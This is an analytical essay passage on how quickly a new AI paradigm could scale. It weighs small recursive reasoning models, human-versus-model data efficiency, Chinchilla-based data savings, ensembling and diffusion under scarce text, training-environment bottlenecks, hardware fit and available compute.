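In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters. It keeps a proposed answer and a set of internal notes in memory. The same network revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process many times. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% and 1.3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on the 2025 contest, lists *Less is More* as the winner of the first prize for papers.

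Training TRM for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100s, or 288 chip-hours. That is around one ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek reported for R1 and the model it started from. But the trained model only works on ARC puzzles. Its training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, so it needs more training for each new puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate models for Sudoku and mazes, and the version that did best at Sudoku, with 87.4%, solved none of the mazes.

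TRM also got worse when it was larger. Doubling its layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the compute about the same, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorized its 1,000 training puzzles. Nobody can draw a useful scaling curve for general intelligence from a model like that. A much larger language model with a purpose-built system around it had already reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

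TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), is relevant to brain-based arguments because its designers took inspiration from the brain in combining a slow network with a fast one. The organization behind ARC-AGI found that this two-speed design raised HRM's score only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Repeatedly revising the answer, which needs no analogy with the brain, raised it from 19% to 39%.

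*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) fixed one of TRM's main limitations with a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway. The model stores what it learns from a puzzle's examples in a memory that changes as it reads them, so it can attempt a new puzzle without further training. It scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT 5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% on its low setting and cost about 11 times as much. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, replicated BDH-CQ's score.

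BDH-CQ's low cost is the cost of running the model. Pathway keeps the training recipe secret, so the amount of compute used for training isn't public. Pathway trained the model on ARC-style puzzles, and it can fail when a familiar task gets slightly longer. After seeing examples with two to four bars, it sorted five bars by height almost perfectly, but it got only 8 of 24 right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight.

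Engdahl and colleagues also report that early experiments with models from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters followed scaling laws like the transformer's. If that holds, the design will probably still need large training runs. Training a 600-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, with all parameters used for each token, would take about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as GPT-4.

### A cheap language model

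*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) adapted the Hierarchical Reasoning Model to language, the most relevant test for a successor to transformers. Training the 1-billion-parameter model took 10²¹ FLOP, or 46 hours on 16 H100s, and cost about $1,500. The model scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The open models in the comparison had 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, used 96 to 432 times as much compute, and scored between 34.6% and 78.9%.

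Most of this saving has little to do with the new design, though it looks close to the kind Byrnes predicts. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with the same compute on the same data.

| Model, each trained with about 10²¹ FLOP | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard training | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Transformer, trained only to produce answers and able to read the whole question at once | 75.1% | 53.2% |
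| HRM-Text, with the same changes to training | 84.5% | 60.7% |

Changes to the transformer's training account for about three quarters of the improvement on GSM8K and three fifths on MMLU. With those changes, the transformer roughly matched Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model that used about 250 times as much compute and scored 75.5% on GSM8K.

The training data also helped. All the models learned from questions and instructions paired with answers, many of them synthetic, rather than from ordinary web text. The 10²¹ FLOP figure leaves out the compute that went into the models that generated the synthetic data. A new paradigm with no earlier models to draw on wouldn't have that data, but one that appeared today could use it.

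HRM-Text also stays close to the existing paradigm, since both of its networks are transformers. *HRM-Text-1B*, Sapient Intelligence's description of the released model, warns that the model isn't a chat assistant. Its creators haven't tested the design with more than a billion parameters, and it did worse on MMLU than some models trained on more data. They suggest that a small model can learn to reason with little compute but still needs a lot of data, or an outside store of facts, to match a large one's knowledge.

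## Would a new paradigm need as much data?

A successor to the transformer could probably learn from far less data, because people do. An adult has heard and read about 200 million words, while leading language models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. However, most known ways of narrowing that gap use more compute. The kind of data a method needs may delay deployment more than the amount does. Training can start immediately if the method learns from existing text, but if it needs robot experience or records of expert work, someone has to collect that data first.

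### The size of the gap

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, or about 280 million tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 36,000 times as much text, and one trained on 200 trillion gets about 700,000 times as much.

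*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. Language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse on many tests. BabyLM is a contest, started in 2023, to narrow that gap. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the harder track. Entrants gained little from training their models on simpler text first.

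The gap also exists for physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training.

### What the comparison leaves out

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. Recordings from guinea pig retinas suggest that a person's two eyes together send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. That is 15 times as much as a collection of 40 trillion tokens holds, if each token carries four bits (about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in total). Patel's estimate for everything a person senses before adulthood is far lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 or more, probably because most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw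 a moment earlier, and nobody knows how much of the repetition to count.

Byrnes and Patel both doubt that this extra input explains much. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual, yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where a missing sense is directly relevant. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence against explanations that depend on the volume of data. A smaller amount of experience could still matter a great deal, since deafblind people touch things, move around and learn what happens when they act.

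Evolution may have done some of the learning in advance, though not by storing trained parameters. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which is less than a gigabyte of data, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes. Evolution could instead have provided a good starting structure, or drives such as curiosity, which take little space to specify. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce these, so developers might need a lot of compute to find equivalents.

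Comparing an adult with an untrained network is also unfair, because the adult benefits from earlier learning. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. People took more than 20 minutes to complete the altered game, up from under two. Pretrained language models benefit from earlier learning too, and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. But Patel points out that even pretrained models need a lot of data for each new skill. AI companies use hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

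People can also choose some of what they learn. They can ask about whatever confuses them and get feedback on their mistakes, while pretraining gives a model the same text whether or not it already knows the content.

These differences explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Byrnes notes that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, train it on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If this were possible, he argues, it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Most of the objections above don't apply to this comparison, because the machine also gets years of prior experience.

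### Could a bigger model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and Patel assumes that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so size could partly explain why people learn from less data. The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much data greater size alone can save.

If a developer divides compute in the best way, the formula's size term is β/α times its data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total loss. The amount of data it needs then falls by a factor of

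(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues originally fitted α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, according to the more precise values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the paper's source files. These constants give a limit of 8.5.

| Model size | Data needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Best size for the compute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times larger | 1/3.7 | 2.7 times as much |
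| 100 times larger | 1/6.0 | 17 times as much |
| 1,000 times larger | 1/7.3 | 140 times as much |
| Infinite | 1/8.5 | Infinite |

Other fits give similar limits. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a limit of 7.1, as do those in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). A newer fit in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives 8.5. A model with one parameter for every synapse in the brain would be 20 times as large as Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model and, by the original constants, would need a little under a quarter of the data.

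The limit is higher for many of the models companies build, because they train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends. For a model trained on ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, making it infinitely large would cut the data it needs 34-fold. After that cut, a model that originally needed 10 trillion tokens would still need about 1,000 times as much data as a person.

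Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That may well be true, but the formula describes transformers trained on each text once with standard settings, so it doesn't limit what other training methods could achieve.

### Using compute to make up for scarce text

The supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Developers therefore have a growing reason to get more out of the same text, and the simplest way is to train on it repeatedly. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text. Its formula for the value of repeated text is

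effective tokens = U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(P − 1)/R))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, P the number of passes and R a constant that sets how slowly repetition loses its value. With R at about 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and ten passes 7.8 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Large models may benefit much less from repeated text. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and found that R falls as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit implies that unlimited repetition is worth about 19 extra copies of the text for the smallest model and four for the largest. For a model the size of Chinchilla, it would be worth about 0.6 of a copy, but this estimate extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained.

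Kim and colleagues studied how best to train a language model on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the data made models worse at predicting new text, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. They prevented this with much stronger regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, a form of regularization. They also combined the predictions of several separately trained models (ensembling). Five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well together as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate by extrapolation that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise that multiple to 5.17.

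Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can be trained to keep most of its improvement. Kim and colleagues used eight 300-million-parameter models to generate training text for a new model of the same size, and the new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. They also tried ensembling when giving an existing 3-billion-parameter model extra math training. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on math benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion tokens.

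*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings on Slowrun, a benchmark that allows only 100 million tokens but almost unlimited compute. The method saves a copy of a model every two passes through the data, then raises the learning rate to push the model toward a different solution. After a warm-up period, each new copy learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. The final system combines the copies, giving more weight to those that help most on text kept out of training.

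| Method | Unique tokens | Passes | Data saving | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 16 each | 3.75 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Eight separate models (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | 32 each | About 10 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| q0 | 100 million | 256 in total | About 12 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| q0, scaled up | 100 million | 960 in total | About 12.9 times | 1.0 × 10²¹ |

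The compute figures come from the 6ND rule, and the number of passes for Kim and colleagues comes from their rule for ensembles. The data savings aren't directly comparable, because the two groups measured them against different standard methods. Both groups used an enormous amount of compute for so little text. A single pass over 100 million tokens with a model sized by Chinchilla's ratio takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the largest q0 run took about 350,000 times as much. Going from 256 to 960 passes almost quadrupled the compute but saved very little extra data.

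A few methods save both data and compute. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns before giving it any text. It then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this approach and ensembling as competing ways to use compute once text runs out. So far, the savings from artificial patterns are much smaller than those from ensembling.

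### Diffusion models and imagined practice

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so it can practice on different hidden tokens each time it sees the same passage. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens for *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached a lower loss of 3.55 after 500. For the diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as useful as fresh text for up to 100 passes.

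*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also finds that diffusion models are more than three times as data-efficient when text is scarce, but that ordinary models do better when it is plentiful. If training makes only one pass through the data, a diffusion model can need up to 16 times as much compute to match an ordinary one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's ratio when compute is the limit. The same method can therefore need less data or more, depending on whether data or compute is scarce.

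Diffusion seems better suited to fields with little data than to general text. The formula from Prabhudesai and colleagues implies that diffusion overtakes ordinary training at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens, and that each tenfold increase in data raises this threshold about 150-fold. For 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 100,000 times GPT-4's training compute. This long extrapolation is very unreliable, but the estimate would have to be too high by a huge factor for diffusion to be the better choice for today's largest text collections.

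The benefit may not require diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly dropping tokens during training, and reports that ordinary models can match it with suitable regularization. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no improvement when they hid tokens from ordinary models, but training those models to predict text in 16 different orders nearly closed the gap with diffusion models. Either way, ordinary models could gain much of the advantage without a new paradigm.

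Systems that learn by acting can also save data by practicing in a learned model of their environment. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns how each game responds to its moves and uses that knowledge to test moves before making them. With the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did much worse than people at several games that require long exploration before any reward.

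Byrnes doesn't think such results are much evidence about the gap between people and machines. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version played only 100 of them on a real board and simulated the rest internally, he would still count all 40 million. People who rehearse something mentally usually stop paying attention to their surroundings, so imagined practice takes up part of their lifetime, as real practice does.

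His objection is reasonable for comparisons with the brain, but a company short of real data would care mainly about the 100 games. The known methods suggest that such a company could save a lot of data if it had spare compute. They are much weaker evidence for Byrnes's view that a successor could save large amounts of both data and compute. The best evidence for that view is still the brain, if the lower estimates of its computation are right.

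### Better data instead of more data

Improvements in data quality can also reduce the compute a model needs. The gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from models between 2019 and 2025 come from an experiment that paired each year's published recipe for an open model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with every year's public text collection. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was far larger and used much more sophisticated filtering. The researchers trained models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks and calculated how much compute each improvement saved. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

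The researchers warn that the balance might be different in large models, since clean data matters more for small ones. Many changes to model design are also meant to keep very large training runs stable, which hardly matters at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The results were sensitive to tuning and the choice of benchmarks, and the experiment didn't cover synthetic data or examples written by experts. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web archive, so developers can't keep making this kind of progress indefinitely.

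Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, believes data also explains much of the progress in larger models. He points out that Qwen 3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its data. This is his judgment from working in the field, not a measurement. It doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' results, because they measured how well models predict text, while Millidge is concerned with how well models do useful tasks.

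A successor that learns from text could use these improved collections from the start. One that needs a different kind of data might have nothing comparable, so its first results could make it look worse than it is.

### When collection sets the delay

Companies can tolerate very inefficient learning if the data already exists. Patel compares a model to a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, but a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. Inefficient learning causes a long delay mainly when someone has to produce the data first.

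| What the method learns from | What has to happen before training |
|---|---|
| Existing text and code | Very little, since companies already have trillions of tokens |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Engineers build training environments |
| Office work | People record their screens or write worked examples |
| Physical skills | People or robots record experience |
| Long projects | The projects run until their results are known |

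*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that each one takes an engineer about a week. If a new method needed 10,000 environments, 200 engineers would take about a year to build them. If it learned efficiently enough to need only 100, the same team could build them in about a week. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards probably spread so fast partly because mathematics and programming already had plenty of problems with checkable answers.

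Robotics is harder because so little training data exists. According to Patel, people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI complex, open-ended tasks. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would accumulate as many hours of experience as a person's waking hours over an 18-year childhood in about a week. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore have enough experience soon after its developers had the robots, if it could combine what different robots learned. If it needed 1,000 times as much experience, the same robots would take 18 years to collect it.

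### Can a better learner avoid years of practice?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. It considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve AI software without many more chips. Those systems would look for a learning algorithm that needs about as little data as a person does, or less.

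Such an algorithm would probably work outside the data center, because learning algorithms transfer to new subjects much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. To teach the AI a job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give it more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

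It also argues that AI systems understand transformers from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs, but would have no such material about a method they had just invented. A few papers of their own wouldn't make up for this if they still learned inefficiently. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Once AI surpassed the best human experts, developers could also no longer improve data quality by collecting what those experts know. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

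Collecting the recordings would also require employers to cooperate. Many companies consider their data their main advantage over competitors, and AI suppliers currently win their business by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects companies to accept deals in which the trained AI works only for the company that supplied the data. Each AI would then have less data to learn from than if companies pooled their records.

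Reed argues that better algorithms can't make up for data that doesn't exist. For most tasks, the available text contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. He compares training on it to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Simulations wouldn't solve this, because AI systems isolated in a data center couldn't tell whether simulated practice was improving their real skills. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Some information doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product that no one has tried to sell.

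For the same reason, Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could recognize a good learning algorithm. Forethought answers that they could develop the algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, from accounting software to online games, and on a few real jobs.

Both sides accept that AI has to learn from real work eventually, so they disagree mostly about how long that takes. Forethought's case seems stronger for jobs people do on computers. Recording can create the missing data quickly, since a thousand people can record 300 years of office work in four months. People also start most jobs without any record of how their predecessors did them. Reed's case is stronger where results take a long time to appear, because recording more people doesn't reveal any sooner whether a five-year investment will pay off.

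## How fast can a promising method be scaled up with existing chips, software and models?

A company with large clusters could probably take a new method from a small experiment to one of the largest training runs in two to three years, if the method suits existing chips. The computation would take about two months. Most of the remaining time would go into fixing problems, preparing data and deciding whether to spend more. A method that needs new chips, or more compute than existing clusters can supply, would take years longer.

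### How long does growth take?

Suppose the largest training run with a new method uses C₀ FLOP, and that amount grows by a factor of g each year. The time until a run uses C* FLOP is

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln g

Going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP is a millionfold increase. If compute grows fourfold a year, this takes about ten years. If it grows tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, it takes two years.

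| Growth in training compute | From 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP | From 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 15 years | 5 years |
| 4 times a year | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 times a year | 8.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times every four months | 2 years | 8 months |

The training compute of methods that already use the largest clusters typically grows four- or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer at that scale can do a bigger run only by getting more chips, training for longer or using its chips more efficiently.

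The training compute used for a new method can at first grow much faster than that of the leading runs, because the chips already exist and developers only have to reassign them from other work. Once the method's runs are as large as the leading ones, its compute can grow only as fast as the clusters do. The time this takes depends on both growth rates, since the leading runs keep growing too. If the leading runs start at 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fourfold a year, a method that starts at 10²⁰ FLOP and grows a thousandfold a year catches up in ln(10⁶) / (ln 1000 − ln 4) ≈ 2.5 years.

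### How reasoning training grew

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the best recent example of this fast early growth. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article *How far can reasoning models scale?*, OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reasoning training as o1 and came out four months after o1's full release. The evidence is an OpenAI chart of math competition scores against training compute. OpenAI didn't say whether the chart counts all training or only the reasoning stage. Epoch AI thinks it counts only the reasoning stage, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart solved about 25% of the problems with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training would probably have solved almost none. Even if Epoch AI is right, a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a growth rate.

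Developers could expand RLVR quickly because it started as a tiny part of training compute. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, for example, used 140,000 H100-hours for its reasoning stage, less than 1% of the compute used to train the model it started from. If a stage takes 1% of training compute, making it ten times larger adds only 9% to the total. Another tenfold increase almost doubles the total, and a third makes the total more than five times as large. A company can run the first two increases on chips it already has, but the third may require a bigger cluster.

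Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, though DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply only about 10²³. From the lower figure, three tenfold increases would have brought the stage to 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI therefore expected reasoning training to reach the size of the largest runs within about a year, then slow to roughly fourfold annual growth. Companies publish so little about this stage that it's hard to check when the slowdown came. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of difficult, varied problems before chips.

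### Two months of computing

A method could physically be scaled up much faster than tenfold every four months. The table shows how long four runs would take, each a hundred times larger than the last, using the chip speed, 25% efficiency and $2 hourly price assumed earlier for H800s.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 14 hours | $225 |
| 10²² | 256 | 2 days | $22,000 |
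| 10²⁴ | 4,096 | 11 days | $2.2 million |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 47 days | $225 million |

If every run worked the first time, the whole series would take about 61 days. A leading company could easily afford the series. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the largest run would cost a little over 2% of that quarter's spending.

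Runs rarely all work the first time. Kimi K2's developers had to correct attention scores that kept growing at full size, and the developers of a new paradigm would have more problems like this. They would also need many experiments at each size. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would cost about $2.3 billion. The two-month figure is therefore a minimum, and it leaves out any pause or review that a company or government requires.

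### Which methods can use existing chips?

A method can be scaled up quickly only if it runs well on chips that companies already have. AI chips perform many simple operations at once, and most of their speed comes from multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers). They also calculate much faster than they read memory. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB200s, which are recent NVIDIA chips, can perform 1,250 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

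| | Suits existing chips | Wastes them |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Many operations at the same time | Long chains in which each step waits for the last |
| Type of operation | Multiplying large matrices | Branching, or many small irregular steps |
| Use of memory | Many operations for each number read | One or two operations for each number read |
| Software | Standard building blocks | New low-level code for each type of chip |

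A method that fits existing chips poorly in effect needs more compute. If a method runs at 2.5% of a chip's peak speed instead of 25%, the 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 15 months on 100,000 chips, or 47 days on a million. By the growth formula, waiting for a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.7 years at fourfold annual growth. The wait might be only four months for a new method that still uses far less compute than the largest clusters provide.

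Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each parameter should change, dates from the 1960s, and by 1989 researchers were using it to train image-recognition networks. But ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication that large networks need, and most of the field took about three decades to accept the approach.

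That changed after researchers began training networks on GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hardware probably wasn't the only obstacle. For much of that time, AI researchers also lacked large collections of labelled images, and until the mid-1990s they mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logic-based AI but made neural networks awkward to write.

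Hooker worries that today's specialized chips make unusual ideas even harder to test. She points to capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects and the relations between an object's parts. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. A researcher who tried them on a GPU might have blamed the idea for a problem that was partly due to the chip. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different hardware, so it is hard to measure how much progress is lost when ideas don't suit the available chips.

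Recent hybrid designs suggest that developers can sometimes make a method fit existing chips better by reorganizing its calculations. The simplest form of linear attention updates its summary one token at a time, which leaves most of an AI chip idle. Developers now split the text into chunks, use matrix multiplication within each chunk and carry the summary from one chunk to the next. Hybrids that use this approach have reached trillions of parameters without a new kind of chip. This partly supports Hooker, since the version that succeeded relied on matrix multiplication. But it also means that a method can be compatible with existing hardware even if its first version is slow.

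The software for hybrids took longer to mature. When MiniMax returned to full attention for M2, its developers partly blamed weak support for linear attention in the software that serves models to users. A method can therefore train efficiently on existing chips but still be hard to turn into a product.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same idea to text diffusion, suggesting that companies might neglect it because they have optimized their hardware for transformers. That example seems weak, because most diffusion language models are themselves transformers, and they work on many tokens at once, which suits AI chips well. Their limited use is more likely due to the extra compute they need when text is plentiful. A method that kept changing its own connections, or that sent signals at irregular times as neurons do, would be much harder to scale up on existing chips.

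### Reusing trained models

Developers can skip most of the compute for a new design if they can build it from a trained model. In October 2025, the startup Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a language model that uses no attention. The company took Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, replaced its attention layers with a recurrent design called power retention, and retrained the model for 60 hours on 32 H100s. That comes to 1,920 chip-hours, or about $4,000.

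The cost was so low only because the company started from a trained transformer, Qwen3-14B. That model has about 14 billion parameters, and if it was trained on all 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen 3, its training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $7 million at the prices in the earlier table. Converting it took roughly 1/1,800 as much compute.

Conversion lets researchers try a new design in a fairly capable model without paying for pretraining. That could make them less likely to pick the wrong method based on small tests. But it doesn't show whether the new design would have learned as well from scratch, because most of the converted model's knowledge came from the transformer. It also can't reveal a steeper scaling curve unless someone then trains the design on a large amount of new data.

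A company can convert an existing model to a new design only if the design can reuse most of the model's parts. Brumby kept the layers between the attention layers, and those layers hold most of a transformer's parameters. A brain-like learner with a different internal structure might not be able to use any of them.

Such a learner could still learn from examples generated by a trained model, which can save a lot of compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first trained on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and its reinforcement learning stage then took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Llama-Nemotron Ultra likewise trained on data from DeepSeek-R1 before its reasoning stage. Byrnes's doubts about making a brain-like learner imitate text would apply here too, so these savings may be largest for methods close to the transformer.

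### Are there spare chips?

A compute overhang is a stock of chips built for one method that a better method could use immediately. In 2020, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones worried in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* about a related situation, in which people have long been able to build a far more powerful system but haven't realized it. He expected GPT-3 to prompt projects a hundred times larger within months.

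GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 33 months after the GPT-3 paper. That is growth of about 4.5-fold a year, close to the usual trend for leading models. Companies had the money for much larger runs in 2020, but they still had to buy the chips and build the clusters.

The boom that followed drew on a different kind of spare capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI chips. Vast amounts of digital text also existed. The article reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

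A method discovered now would have far more installed hardware to use than earlier methods had. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, counted by peak speed, and had perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, up from 100,000 two years earlier. The 100,000-chip run in the earlier table would have used about 6% of OpenAI's total.

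Companies already use these chips to answer users' questions, run experiments and choose what people see on social media, so they have to give up some of that work to train a new kind of model. But a company can change its priorities much faster than it can build a data center. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so a smaller developer could rent a large cluster from someone else. Even Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. At the assumed efficiency, that site could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 16 days.

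Renting GPUs has become harder. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price has risen by about 30% in 2026, so the $2 used in these calculations may be too low. The largest developers are also taking a growing share of the supply. If two companies had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total only tripled, they would have 80% after about five years. Their growth would then have to slow to match that of the total supply. Huge clusters would still be available for a new method, and the leading runs it had to catch up with would be growing more slowly.

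### When existing clusters aren't enough

A company can get more compute from a cluster by running it for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that leading runs will reach that length around 2027.

The reason for the limit is that a run uses the methods and chips available when it starts. If these improve at a continuous rate r, a run that starts T years before its deadline is less efficient by a factor of e^(−rT) than one that starts at the end. The useful work it completes is proportional to

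T × e^(−rT)

This is greatest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That makes r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, so the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The uncertainty in those two rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

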